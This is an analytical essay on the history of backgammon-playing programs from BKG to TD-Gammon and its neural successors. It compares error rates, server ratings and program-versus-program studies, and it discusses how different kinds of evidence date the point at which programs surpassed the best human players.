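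A harder case came from the final of the 1988 World Cup, where Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4. He used two of the fours to hit a checker and close his 4-point, and the other two to move a pair from his 11-point to his 7-point. Kent Goulding, Robertie and Nack Ballard, who were commenting on the match, all approved. TD-Gammon selected the same move for the first two fours but used the other two to move the rear pair from the 21-point to the 17-point.

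The traditional view held that the 21-point was a better anchor than the 17-point and the 7-point a better block than the 11-point, so TD-Gammon's play kept the worse point in both cases. Its rollout nevertheless put its own choice ahead by nearly a tenth of a point. Tesauro wrote that most experts were willing to accept this result, and that the 17-point seemed to be a much better anchor than most people had realised. If those experts were right, four leading players had missed a large error, and an expert's approval is weaker evidence of good play than it seems.

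### The games against Robertie and Davis

In his 2002 paper, *Programming Backgammon Using Self-Teaching Neural Nets*, Tesauro used rollouts to analyse the moves and doubling decisions of TD-Gammon and its human opponents. According to *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, he concluded that version 3.1 had a "lopsided advantage" over top humans in moving the checkers and a "slight edge" in doubling.

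The textbook does not give the numbers behind this. An encyclopedia account of the program does, and assigns them to two of the series, Robertie's in 1993 and Malcolm Davis's in 1998. Its figures are points lost per game through errors:

| Series | Program's moves | Opponent's moves | Program's doubling | Opponent's doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robertie, 1993 (version 2.1) | 0.163 | 0.188 | 0.013 | 0.081 |
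| Davis, 1998 (version 3.1) | 0.050 | 0.183 | not given | not given |

The direction agrees with the textbook's summary, but the exact values come only from the encyclopedia. If they are right, TD-Gammon's moves were better than Davis's by 0.133 points per game, or about 13 points over 100 games, but it finished eight points behind. Luck and doubling together must account for the difference of about 21 points, which is unremarkable when the standard deviation over 100 games is about 30. BKG had won its earlier match against Villa, although Berliner judged that it had played worse than Villa.

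A doubling error is measured by the equity given up at the moment of the decision, so the 32 points that TD-Gammon lost after one bad double are consistent with the "slight edge" in doubling. If the program wrongly raised the cube from 8 to 16 and gave up, say, a fifth of the stake at the time, the error amounted to 1.6 points. Most of the remaining loss would count as luck.

Robertie's session also looks different when judged by errors, which lost the program 0.176 points per game and Robertie 0.269. On that basis the program should have won by nearly four points instead of losing by one. Nearly three quarters of its advantage came from doubling, one of the two areas where he had found fault with it. He may well have been right about those faults, but his own doubling errors lost about six times as many points as the program's.

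Error totals vary much less from game to game than scores do. Nobody seems to have published how much they varied in these series, but suppose each player's total had a standard deviation of a quarter of a point per game. Over 100 games, the difference between the players would have a standard error of about 0.035, so a difference of 0.133 would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Over Robertie's 40 games, the standard error would be about 0.056, so his deficit of 0.025 in moving the checkers could easily be due to chance, and even the total difference of 0.093 would not be conclusive.

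No modern software analysis of the match between BKG and Villa appears to have been published either, though it would have only about 150 real choices to cover. Zare's equation can be used to estimate roughly how much luck such an analysis might find. BKG's chance of winning was 50 percent at the start of the match and 100 percent at the end. Berliner gave a good intermediate player about one chance in three against a world-class opponent, so such a player's extra errors lower its chances by about 17 percentage points on average. If BKG played at that level, it needed about 67 points of luck to win.

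Cooke had promised to concede the dispute over how BKG played a 2-2 if Danny Kleinman, whom he considered the game's best analyst, sided with the computer. A rollout that took the score into account would serve in place of Kleinman's judgment.

### Programs judging programs

All this evidence can be criticized as circular. TD-Gammon's own rollouts supported its choices in the opening and in the 4-4 position. Another program is not a fully independent check, because *Applications and Case Studies* reports that JellyFish, Snowie and GNU Backgammon also taught themselves and were inspired by TD-Gammon. If all these programs shared a weakness, a person's better move would be scored as an error. Neither the textbook nor the encyclopedia names the program that rolled out the games against Robertie and Davis.

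An independent rollout addresses the simplest form of the objection, that one network happens to misevaluate the position on the board, because a second program with different weights plays the position out to the end of the game. But if both programs mishandle the same kind of position later in the game, the rollout will contain the same error.

Exact tables remove the problem for endings in which the two sides have passed each other and few checkers remain. The tables give the true chances, as in White's ending with the 2-1, so an analyst can check any program or person against them. But no table covers the opening slot, Sylvester's 4-4 or the bold plays that impressed Woolsey, which were the kinds of decision TD-Gammon was supposed to make better than people.

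Zare noted in 2000 that Snowie, JellyFish, GNU Backgammon and two other programs differed over equities and sometimes over the correct play, so at least one of them had to be wrong each time. When separately trained programs agree, an accident of training is unlikely to be the reason, but they could still share a fault that comes from self-play or from the inputs they have in common. The disagreements could be small. In Zare's match, Snowie's strongest setting rated JellyFish's errors at about 0.02 on the scale where a win is +1, although this was a single game and most of its plays were straightforward.

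With about 15 real choices per game, a bias would have to average nearly 0.009 points per decision in the program's favour to account for Davis's whole deficit of 0.133. A shared blind spot could do that if it came up often enough, but small scattered mistakes would tend to cancel. The method also did not always favour the program, since Woolsey used rollouts in his study and still found technical positions that TD-Gammon played worse than he did.

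A luck-adjusted score would answer the objection more directly, because it remains unbiased even if the program estimating the luck misjudges the same positions as TD-Gammon. If Zare's guess about the remaining noise is right, the standard error for the 100 games against Davis would fall from 0.30 to between 0.03 and 0.06 points per game, small enough to detect an advantage of 0.133. The calculation needs only a complete record of the games, but neither account of Tesauro's analysis reports such a score.

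## Commercial neural programs: contests, ratings and use by experts

IBM never sold TD-Gammon, so most players could only play against it on an internet server. From December 1994, anyone with a Windows computer could buy Fredrik Dahl's JellyFish for $110, and a version that did rollouts followed for another $110. Over the next 15 years, Snowie, GNU Backgammon and eXtreme Gammon each gave players a stronger program to consult.

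### Networks, search and rollouts

JellyFish trained by self-play, as TD-Gammon did, and users chose how far ahead it looked. Level 5 compared the positions after each legal play without searching further. Level 6 also considered the opponent's next roll and reply, and version 2 added level 7, which looked one turn further ahead with a simplified search. In the newsgroup discussion that Pedersen started in January 1995, Kit Woolsey wrote that level 6 ran well on his Pentium but took too long on his laptop. Level 5 was fast enough for rollouts. JellyFish also spread the early rolls evenly across the games of a rollout, as eXtreme Gammon later did.

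Harald Wittmann, a computer science student in Passau, Germany, wrote Mloner after reading about TD-Gammon. He explained his approach in Backgammon Galore's *Computers Battle it Out*, a 1996 club newsletter. He wanted a small, fast network because he thought looking further ahead helped more than using a slightly better but slower network. Mloner looked two rolls ahead, and a third would have taken too long on his 90 MHz Pentium.

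Snowie divided the work among seven networks, and the setting that players usually compared with other programs also looked two rolls ahead. GNU Backgammon is the best documented of these programs because its code is public. *PureTD* (Strehl, 2026) describes the program's three networks, each with about 30,000 weights: one for races, one for ordinary contact, and one for "crashed" positions, a special class of contact positions. GNU Backgammon's developers first trained the networks by self-play and then refined them on selected positions, using rollout results as the correct answers. The program uses exact tables for common endings.

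Xavier Dufaure de Citres has not published how he trained eXtreme Gammon, but its search is better documented. The "Roller" settings make a short rollout part of every decision. With the XGR+ setting, version 1 played 360 games from a position, stopped each after seven turns and averaged the network's estimates of the resulting positions. According to GNU Backgammon's manual, stopping early can work because the games end in different positions, so the network's errors partly cancel. As with TD-Gammon's estimates, the remaining errors harm doubling decisions more than move choices.

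Doubling was an afterthought in both GNU Backgammon and eXtreme Gammon, as in TD-Gammon. Their networks estimate equity without the cube, and formulas that Rick Janowski published in 1993 convert the estimate. With no gammons, the lowest winning chance at which a player should accept a double is

0.5 / (2 + 0.5x),

where x runs from 0, if owning the cube is worth nothing, to 1, if its owner can always redouble at the perfect moment. The first case gives the 25 percent of Zehr's example and the second gives 20 percent. Programmers choose a value in between by experiment. At x = 0.7, a player can accept with about 21 percent.

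### What a server rating measured

FIBS, the First Internet Backgammon Server, let people and programs play each other by telnet. Everyone started with a rating of 1500, and after each match points passed from the loser to the winner. The formula assumed that a player rated D points above an opponent would win a match to n points with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D√n/2000)).

A rating summarises a player's results against other players on the server. It does not directly measure points per game, and two players could have the same rating even if one was better at checker play and the other at doubling.

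On 27 December 1994 John Bazigos found JellyFish, playing at level 5 without look-ahead, in 38th place among about 1,700 players, with a rating of 1820. TD-Gammon was 12th, with a rating slightly more than 50 points higher. By the 1996 newsletter, JellyFish had reached 1875 and Mloner 1974. A version of Mloner that played only one-point matches was rated 2077, but that rating is hard to compare with the other two because such matches have no doubling or gammons. Anthon's manual later put GNU Backgammon at about 2100, among the top five of more than 6,000 players.

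Mloner's 99-point lead over JellyFish implies that it should have won about 56 percent of five-point matches between them. Luck could account for much of that lead. When established players met in a match to n points, the winner gained 4√n rating points multiplied by the chance the formula had given the loser. Under this rule, the rating of a player whose skill never changes varies with a standard deviation of about 42 points, whatever the length of the matches. The difference between two such ratings has a standard deviation of about 59 points. The gap between TD-Gammon and JellyFish in 1994 was smaller than one such standard deviation, and the gap between Mloner and JellyFish in 1996 was smaller than two.

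It is also hard to judge from the ranks how the programs compared with the best humans. Eleven accounts stood above TD-Gammon in 1994, and some of their owners had probably had a lucky month. Leading professionals may not have played on the free server at all, and those who did had no particular reason to play their best. The ratings do show that neural programs could regularly beat a large and varied group of people, which nobody had established for BKG or for TD-Gammon in its exhibition games.

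### Three hundred matches between JellyFish and Mloner

Dahl and Wittmann played their programs against each other on FIBS in three sets of 100 five-point matches. Both said they did it for fun, and Dahl added that he thought it would be good advertising. JellyFish played the first set at level 6 under the name "idiot". In the second set it searched one turn deeper, with simplifications, and in the third it used a modified version of that search. For the first 80 matches of the third set, a calculation error made it double too late.

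Neither author's account gives the scores. Wittmann wrote that they soon recognised that neither program was strong enough to outplay the other, and that a few hundred short matches would probably not give a clear result. A calculation from the FIBS ratings supports him. If the ratings were right, Mloner should have won about 169 of the 300 matches, while two equal programs would win 150 each. The standard deviation is nearly nine matches, so even the full difference in rating would barely have stood out from chance. The changes to JellyFish between sets make it harder still to treat the 300 matches as a single test.

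Experts wanted to study the games even though the players were all programs. Bill Robertie asked for a printed copy, and Walter Trice featured one of the matches in a local newsletter.

### Michael Depreli's comparisons

Giving strong programs the same decisions is a better way to compare them. Michael Depreli did this three times, and *Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?* collects his results. For the first study, in 2005, he had Snowie 3.2 and GNU Backgammon 0.12 play 500 games. He rolled out the 626 positions where at least one program disagreed with the others by more than a small amount, then added up the equity each program lost by its choices. The 2010 study used 500 new games and counted errors of any size, which raised the number of decisions to 4,903. In 2012 he and several helpers repeated the rollouts with eXtreme Gammon 2.

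| Program and setting | 2005 | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JellyFish 3.5 | 28.7 | | |
| Snowie 3 | 20.3 | | |
| Snowie 4, 3-ply | 12.5 | 45.0 | |
| GNU Backgammon 0.14, 2-ply | 11.0 | 42.4 | |
| GNU Backgammon 1.00, 2-ply | | | 21.0 |
| eXtreme Gammon 1, 3-ply | | 35.7 | 31.2 |
| eXtreme Gammon 1, XGR+ | | 16.4 | 13.3 |
| eXtreme Gammon 2, 3-ply | | | 16.3 |
| eXtreme Gammon 2, XGR++ | | | 4.2 |

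The figures are points of equity lost over 500 games, counting both sides' decisions. The first column cannot be compared with the others because it leaves out small errors. The 2012 figure for GNU Backgammon comes from eXtreme Gammon's own website, which reproduces Depreli's results.

Snowie did the rollouts used to judge plays in 2005, yet GNU Backgammon 0.14 came out slightly ahead of Snowie 4. GNU Backgammon did them in 2010, yet eXtreme Gammon came out ahead at the same depth. If a program's rollouts tend to favour its own kind of play, both results are stronger than they look. The 2012 figures lack this safeguard, because eXtreme Gammon 2 was measured against its own rollouts. By those rollouts, the GNU Backgammon rollouts used as the correct answers in 2010 lost 6.3 points, more than XGR++ lost when choosing its plays. Errors in the new rollouts must account for some of that gap, though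 probably the smaller part.

Looking further ahead did not always help. In 2010, GNU Backgammon's 3-ply setting lost 10.3 points through wrong doubles, while its 2-ply setting lost 1.7. This is probably because a search of odd depth ends with the other player to roll, which reverses the effect of any tendency of the network to overrate the side on roll. Users were advised to avoid 3-ply for doubling.

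Depreli's totals also show why contests between these programs did so little to establish which was stronger. In the 2005 totals, JellyFish lost 17.7 points more than GNU Backgammon 0.14 over 500 games. Those totals cover both sides of each game, so if the two programs played each other, JellyFish would lose an average of about 0.018 points per game, plus whatever the smaller errors added. With a standard deviation of three points per game, it would take about 115,000 games for an edge of that size to equal two standard errors. When a reader asked who had won the 500 games of the 2010 study, Tom Keith, who runs the site, did not know and thought it was perhaps better not to know.

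Keith calls JellyFish comparable to the best human players in the world. Depreli's studies alone cannot support this comparison, because no human player answered the same questions.

### From second opinion to standard

Some experts trusted JellyFish before it was on sale. Bazigos reported that he and Woolsey had used it through most of 1994, and that he now gave its rollouts "oracle status" wherever no exact table was available. Woolsey was more cautious, writing in January 1995 that JellyFish played well enough that its rollouts could usually be trusted, whereas results from Expert Backgammon, the best program on sale before it, should be treated with skepticism.

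Igor Sheyn, another participant in that discussion, had overheard Robertie say that TD-Gammon was significantly better than JellyFish at level 6. Robertie's example was a back game in which JellyFish would double and predict that the opponent would decline, although he thought the position was clearly not yet a double. Woolsey, who had given hundreds of positions to both programs, agreed about the example. He found TD-Gammon stronger in back games and in battles between blockades, and JellyFish stronger in attacks and in most choices between bold and safe plays. Overall, he slightly preferred JellyFish.

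Two of the best players in the world disagreed about which program was stronger, and each could point to positions that one of the programs misplayed. Experts still had to know which program to trust in which kinds of position. In the same discussion, Toni Wuersch warned that networks trained against themselves practise only against their own style. He predicted that people would develop strategies against the programs and against players who trusted them.

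Bazigos's favourite discovery came from JellyFish's rollouts, which supported using an opening 6-4 to close the 2-point. Experts usually dismissed or ridiculed this play. Bazigos adopted it, though he wrote that he "wouldn't stake [his] soul on it". He recalled that TD-Gammon had made the same play until Tesauro restricted it to more conventional openings.

According to Backgammon Galore's *Backgammon Matches*, the winner of a 1995 tournament on FIBS received as a prize a critique of one match by three "experts": Woolsey, TD-Gammon and JellyFish. That September Stig Eide had JellyFish play 1,000 money games against itself, and 35.4 percent were won for a single point. In *1000 Jellyfishgames*, Woolsey (1995) used the results as evidence of correct doubling play. Since most one-point games end when a player declines the first double, he took the remaining 64.6 percent as a guide to how often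 players should accept it.

*Snowie 4*, a review published by Backgammon Galore in November 2002, observed that each new program had discredited its predecessor. Snowie 4 evaluated back games and positions where both sides hold blockades much better than earlier programs did, and this changed its ranking of plays even for the opening 2-1. Experts had largely given up the slot with that roll ten years before because of TD-Gammon's rollouts, and rollouts with later programs had not favoured it either. Snowie 4 ranked the slot first in most situations.

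One response was to compare the results of several programs. In March 2003 Albert (2003) forwarded to a mailing list the results of Depreli's rollouts of a single back game position with all the leading programs. He thought the rollouts that used GNU Backgammon without look-ahead had been "amazingly precise". In Backgammon Galore's *Game number 7*, from that year's match between Royset and Tissona, rollouts of 1,296 games accompany the experts' comments. Casper van der Tak still explained why one play was better than another, and the rollout measured the difference between them.

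Claims that programs were better than people appeared in the same years. The web page *the neural net backgammon programs*, last updated in January 2001, drew on Woolsey's research and called the top programs world-class. It said there were no large obstacles to "eventually" creating a program that was unquestionably stronger than any human. In the abstract of *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), Tesauro wrote that TD-Gammon with shallow look-ahead surpassed even the best human players, and that at least two other neural programs also appeared capable of superhuman play. The abstract does not name them, but JellyFish and Snowie are the obvious candidates.

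By 2017 even the Gammon Press, Robertie's publishing house, described eXtreme Gammon, at any of its higher levels, as considerably stronger than the best humans. It made exceptions for massive back games and certain positions where one side must contain a checker, which had come up too rarely for the program to learn from them.

Tournament rules have since begun using programs to help decide the winner. In the Ultimate Backgammon Championship, which began in 2019, the winner of each seven-point match gets one point and the player with the lower error rate gets another. Backgammon Galaxy's *UBC2026 Final* (2026) traces the idea of a tournament based on skill to Paul Magriel in 1973, but Magriel had no referee that both players would accept. Backgammon Galaxy now scores the errors with its own rollouts, which run on a faster version of GNU Backgammon.

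### The gap in 2026

Players usually quote error rates as a performance rating, or PR, which is 500 times the average equity lost per decision. A PR of 2.5 means an average loss of 0.005 points per decision, which is the limit of eXtreme Gammon's world champion band. Backgammon Galaxy sets its highest grade at the same number, so it appears to use the same scale.

The lowest average in its list is 2.11, by Masayuki Mochizuki of Japan in the 2021 final. Thomas Kristensen of Denmark is next with 2.34, and only 13 players have averaged below 3 in one of the championship's events. The list uses each player's best event, so it somewhat overstates how well they usually play. Zdenek Zizka of the Czech Republic averaged 2.72 over 12 matches when he kept his title in 2025, and his opponent averaged 2.78. Over a longer record, USBGF rates Marty Storer, who criticised BKG's 2-2 in 1991, at 3.19. Only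 three Americans have earned his class of grandmaster title.

Programs make far smaller errors. In Depreli's 2012 study, eXtreme Gammon 2 had a PR of 0.45 at 3-ply and 0.11 at XGR++. In February 2026, the developer of the commercial program BGBlitz (2026) reported average PRs between 0.29 and 0.42 for its new network, depending on search depth. His own test covered only 20 five-point matches, but the results fall in the range that Depreli found for other programs.

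Depreli's games contained about 18 real decisions for each side. A player at 2.72 facing a program at 0.33 would give up about 0.09 points per game (2.39/500 × 18), and more after a double. That is close to the tenth of a point that Zehr called a wide gap in skills.

The two kinds of figure come from different positions. Depreli's positions arose in games between programs, and people may steer into more of the back games that programs handle badly. The rollouts used to judge plays are also imperfect. Backgammon Galaxy compared rollouts by eXtreme Gammon and GNU Backgammon on 1,721 positions in which its users had blundered, and found an average difference in equity of 0.017 points, though much of that cancels when two plays are compared. The GNU Backgammon rollouts that lost 6.3 points in 2012 would have had a PR of less than 0.2, so the disagreement between good rollouts is small compared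 with a human deficit of more than 2.

Today's leading players learned from these programs. At 18 decisions per game, Zizka's 2.72 amounts to about 0.1 points lost per game, while by the encyclopedia's figures Malcolm Davis lost 0.183 points per game in 1998 through checker play alone. The two calculations may treat doubled stakes differently, but they suggest that the best players have improved a good deal, and that programs would have a larger lead over the experts of the 1990s than over today's.

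Even the best still have trouble with the way doubling affects ordinary moves. Strehl gives an example in which Zizka chose a play that, ignoring the cube, won more often than the correct one, won more gammons and backgammons, and lost fewer of each. But it was a major error, because the two plays left the players with different prospects for using the cube.

Strehl counts at least four strong new programs in 2026 and presents his own network, which learned the whole game, including doubling, by self-play. It beat GNU Backgammon without looking ahead, even though GNU Backgammon searched one turn ahead. The developer of Open Sage, another new program, reports that it is roughly as strong as eXtreme Gammon, though Strehl cautions that such comparisons leave out computing time. The makers of HedgeHog, a third new program, had one of their models play ten million money games against GNU Backgammon's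 network, with neither looking ahead. The HedgeHog model won by an average of 0.071 points per game, with a standard error of about 0.001.

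## How the choice of evidence moves the date

No series between a program and a leading player has been long enough to show when programs moved ahead. TD-Gammon played only 229 games in its four series against people, while two programs can play ten million against each other. The date must therefore come from some other kind of evidence, and it can be 1979 or nearly forty years later depending on which kind is used.

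### One start and four possible ends

A program enters the human range when it first plays as well as a beginner. At least four events could mark the end of the crossing:

- A program beats a reigning champion in a match for the first time.
- Good judges estimate that a program is level with the best players in the long run.
- A program loses less equity through errors than the best players do.
- Experts generally accept that programs play better than people.

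The research group AI Impacts has estimated how long programs took to cross the human range in other games. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the start of that crossing to about 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated his checkers program on television. The group did not know how well the program played, so it inferred beginner level from a claim that IBM's share price rose 15 points when the company showed the program to shareholders. It called this weak evidence. The paper dates the end of the crossing to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew with pancreatic cancer. Chinook never beat Tinsley, and the group concluded that it seemed close to his level. The 1994 date therefore marks estimated parity, although the group's table labels it superhuman and gives 38 years for the crossing.

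*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) starts from the May 2017 match in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Grace noted that this did not prove AlphaGo was better overall, so she also considered a later version, revealed that October, which had won 89 of 100 games against the one that beat Ke. If odds multiply, as rating systems assume, the later version would be better than Ke as long as the earlier one could beat him in more than 11 percent of games, which is easy to believe after its match win.

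AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses ratings rather than match results to date when programs passed the best humans. The group did not count Deep Blue's 1997 win over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, because winning a match does not establish a higher rating. It chose 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 and Kasparov, then the highest-rated human, was rated 2851. Counting from a 1957 program, crossing the human range took 49 years, but it would have taken 40 if the group had used Deep Blue's match as the end.

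Neither method works well for backgammon. Grace's second step requires one program to beat another by a huge margin, as Go programs can. After 100 games against Davis, TD-Gammon 3.1 could still have been 0.68 points per game behind him, so a later program would have to beat version 3.1 by more than that. But by the encyclopedia's figures, version 3.1 lost only 0.05 points per game through its moves, so a better player could not gain nearly enough.

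Comparing a program's rating with the top human rating tends to date the crossing too late. *FIBS Elo ratings basics* (2015) puts the very best players on the FIBS server above 2000, but some of them are there partly through luck. If chance moves ratings with a standard deviation of 42 points, the highest-rated of 100 equally skilled players will on average be about 105 points above their true level, an advantage that a program with a single account doesn't have.

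AI Impacts has not dated backgammon. Its *Range of human performance* lists chess, Go, draughts, StarCraft and the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included backgammon in a table in *Superintelligence* (2014), with 1979 for BKG 9.8's win over Villa and 1992 for TD-Gammon reaching championship level. He noted that Berliner later attributed the 1979 win to the dice. He also wrote that programs had since far surpassed the best players, but did not say when they passed them. His 1992 date is a year before Robertie's session with TD-Gammon 2.1.

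### Beginner level in the 1970s

BKG 8.0, the 1977 version, lost both its matches in the university championship. But even a player as good as its opponents would lose both matches one time in four, and the other entrants may have been well above beginner level. The best commercial machine was not far behind BKG 8.0.

Home video games give more direct evidence, because beginners played against them. According to Atari Archive, a history of early console games, the first backgammon cartridge came out in December 1977 for the Fairchild Channel F, but it had no computer opponent. Atari's cartridge of November 1979 had one. Its programmer, Craig Nelson, knew nothing about backgammon when he started. Julio Kaplan, a chess master who also played backgammon well, supplied the right move whenever the program made a bad one, and the team readjusted the program's weights to fit. David Ahl, who reviewed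 the cartridge that month, thought it a good challenge for beginning to intermediate players. Nelson thought it probably played rather badly, and that people enjoyed beating it.

Scores against an expert are a poor measure of how well the weakest programs move their checkers, because bad doubling can make a program that moves like a beginner score worse than any beginner would. A participant in the 1991 newsgroup discussion copied out results from *Inside Backgammon*, whose publisher had a world-class player test commercial programs, usually over 100 games. Two hand-held machines reviewed in 1989 each lost 15.63 points per game. A person who conceded every game at the start would lose only one point per game. The machines' checker play cannot explain such a large loss, but their use of the doubling cube can. A similar machine would double whenever it led in the race, even with checkers trapped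 behind six closed points. The two weakest machines would have done still worse if a bug had not stopped the cube at 64.

A reasonable start is 1977, give or take two or three years. The four end points then give these crossings:

| End point | Date | Years from 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| First win over a champion | 1979 | 2 |
| Estimated parity | 1993 | 16 |
| Lower error rate | 1993–1998 | 16–21 |
| General acceptance | 2002–2017 | 25–40 |

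The date based on error rates depends on which people count as the best. Version 2.1 lost less through errors than Robertie did in 1993, but more than Zdenek Zizka does today. Version 3.1's moves in 1998 would probably compare well even with Zizka's. AI Impacts noted the same complication in chess, where learning from programs has probably raised the highest human ratings.

No single date marks when people accepted that programs had passed the best human players. Schaeffer (2001) counted backgammon among the games with world-class programs, which suggests parity rather than superiority. The dates in the table run from Tesauro's 2002 claim of superhuman play to the Gammon Press's 2017 judgement of eXtreme Gammon. Bostrom's table shows that the idea had spread well beyond backgammon players by 2014.

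### Why a first win comes early

Suppose a program has a chance p of winning each match against a champion, and the matches are independent. Its chance of at least one win in n matches is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Berliner gave a good intermediate player one chance in three of winning a match. A program with that chance would have about an 87 percent chance (1 − (2/3)⁵) of winning at least one of five matches, but only about a 21 percent chance of winning most of them. A first-win rule ignores the losses, so a program weaker than the champion can satisfy it by playing enough matches.

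The date of the first win over a champion depends on how many matches people arrange. Suppose programs' chance of winning a match rises over five years from 10 percent to 20, 30, 40 and finally 50. With one match a year, they have about a 70 percent chance of winning one before they are level with the champion. With five matches a year, they have a 41 percent chance of winning at least one in the first year.

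Villa was the only world champion BKG played in its recorded competitions, so the win was less of a fluke than a first success after many failures would have been. But a single win at odds of two to one against is still not unusual.

Games without dice have this problem too, though dice make it worse. Levy (1984), in *The intelligent gamer*, recalled that The Moor, an Othello program from his London company, won a tournament game against the reigning world champion, Hiroshi Inoue, in June 1981. Bostrom's table gives 1997 as the date for Othello, when Logistello won all six games of a match against the champion, Takeshi Murakami. If a single win were enough, the date would be 16 years earlier.

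Dating parity from a close score can also put it too early. Over 100 games against the champion, a program as weak as Robertie thought BKG was will suffer a statistically clear defeat only about one time in five, so anyone who treats "no clear difference" as "equal" will usually conclude that the program has reached parity.

### Why a clear victory comes late

Under the opposite rule, a program would count as having passed the best players only after it had beaten a leading player by more than luck could reasonably explain. In a 100-game series, that means winning by more than about 60 points. A program with a true edge of a tenth of a point per game would do this in about one series in 21, so at one series a year it would take about 21 years on average to satisfy the rule.

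In practice the wait could be longer, because people stopped arranging such series. Once experts use a program to correct their play, they have little reason to spend months confirming that it can beat them.

Comparing error rates avoids most of this delay, but somebody has to do the analysis. TD-Gammon played Davis in 1998, and Tesauro didn't publish his study of the games until 2002. Readers can easily confuse the year a program first played better than people with the year somebody showed that it had.

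People usually accept that a program has passed the best players later still, but a few do so early. In September 1991, a participant in the newsgroup discussion reported seeing an IBM program at a conference in Seattle that was "supposedly" better than almost anybody. This was probably an early TD-Gammon, and version 1.0 lost to leading players later that year.

### Publicity and the apparent speed of progress

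Newspapers report a program's win over a champion because readers do not expect it. A win is most surprising when the program is clearly weaker, so the most newsworthy wins tend to be the ones that owed the most to luck. If ten programs each played a champion once with a one-in-three chance of winning, they would win three or four of the matches, and a reader who heard only about the wins would think that programs never lost.

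Publicity can also exaggerate the strength of the opponent. When Samuel's checkers program beat Robert Nealey in 1962, IBM's *Research News* called Nealey a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. AI Impacts quotes Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the Chinook project, as saying that Nealey did not win the state title until 1966 and that his results had never justified his claim to be a master.

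Impressions formed this way can last. The 1991 discussion began when someone asked about a claim that some backgammon programs were better than any human. Marty Storer replied that the claim was false and probably came from someone who had heard about the Villa match, played 12 years earlier. Another participant remembered that BKG had made eight or nine mistakes, but thought the match had been to nine points.

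Counting BKG 9.8's lucky win in 1979 as the end of the crossing also distorts the history, because backgammon programs would then have crossed the human range in only two years. AI Impacts gives 38 years for draughts and more than 30 for Go, and its *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) gives about 21 for StarCraft, so backgammon would look implausibly easy. Programs would then seem to have got worse over the next decade, because Tesauro described Neurogammon, the best program of 1989, as a strong intermediate player.

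Robertie's estimates give a more believable history than the first-win date, which puts all the progress before 1979 and hides the effect of self-play. Between BKG in 1979 and TD-Gammon 1.0 in 1991, the gap to the best players shrank by only about a hundredth of a point per game each year. Over the next two years it shrank about ten times as fast, and version 2.1 nearly closed it. These are one expert's estimates and the rates are rough, but they place the fast progress after the introduction of self-play.

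### Does 1979 still count?

Defenders of the 1979 milestone argue that luck can decide a match only if the weaker side is good enough to take advantage of it. Levy conceded that BKG had the better dice but wrote that nobody could attribute a 7–1 score against a world champion "entirely to good luck". Berliner argued that a player needs comparable skill to compete on nearly equal terms with a world-class opponent, and that no program had yet done so in bridge or poker.

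The skill a player needs for a fair chance of winning depends on the game and the length of the contest. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017) estimated that online poker involves about as much skill as chess would if a coin flip decided three out of four games. A player with no chance in real chess would still win 37.5 percent of the time in that version, so beating a champion once would not prove skill.

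Skill matters more in a seven-point backgammon match than in a one-point match. A beginner wins a one-point match against a master about one time in four, so the odds are 3 to 1 against. Under the FIBS formula, the odds in a seven-point match rise to 3 to the power √7, or about 18 to 1, which gives the beginner roughly a 5 percent chance, though *FIBS Elo ratings basics* expresses doubt that there is a strong theoretical reason for the square root. BKG's win is therefore strong evidence that it was better than a beginner, as Levy argued. It is very weak evidence for Berliner's claim of "comparable" skill, because he estimated that a good intermediate player would win such a match one time in three.

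A comparison with chess shows how much weaker than a champion BKG could have been. Berliner thought BKG was about as good at backgammon as Northwestern University's program, CHESS 4.7, was at chess. Levy, who had won a bet in 1978 by beating the latest version of that program, put its rating at around 1850. A master needs 2200, and Bobby Fischer was rated 2780 when he retired. By the standard rating formula, an 1850 player would score about one point in 200 games against Fischer. If Berliner's comparison was right, BKG had a real chance against Villa with a level of skill that would have given a chess program almost no chance against a champion.

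On a rough scale that Bray printed, BKG had still covered most of the range of human skill by 1979. The scale counts the steps from a total beginner to the top player, with the player on each step losing 70 to 75 percent of the time to the one above. Backgammon has eight steps when played in 25-point matches. A good intermediate with a one-in-five chance of beating the top player in such a match would be between one and two steps from the top. The Villa match could not show whether BKG had covered the rest of the range. Berliner wrote that a longer series, or several short ones, would have been much more useful for judging its strength.
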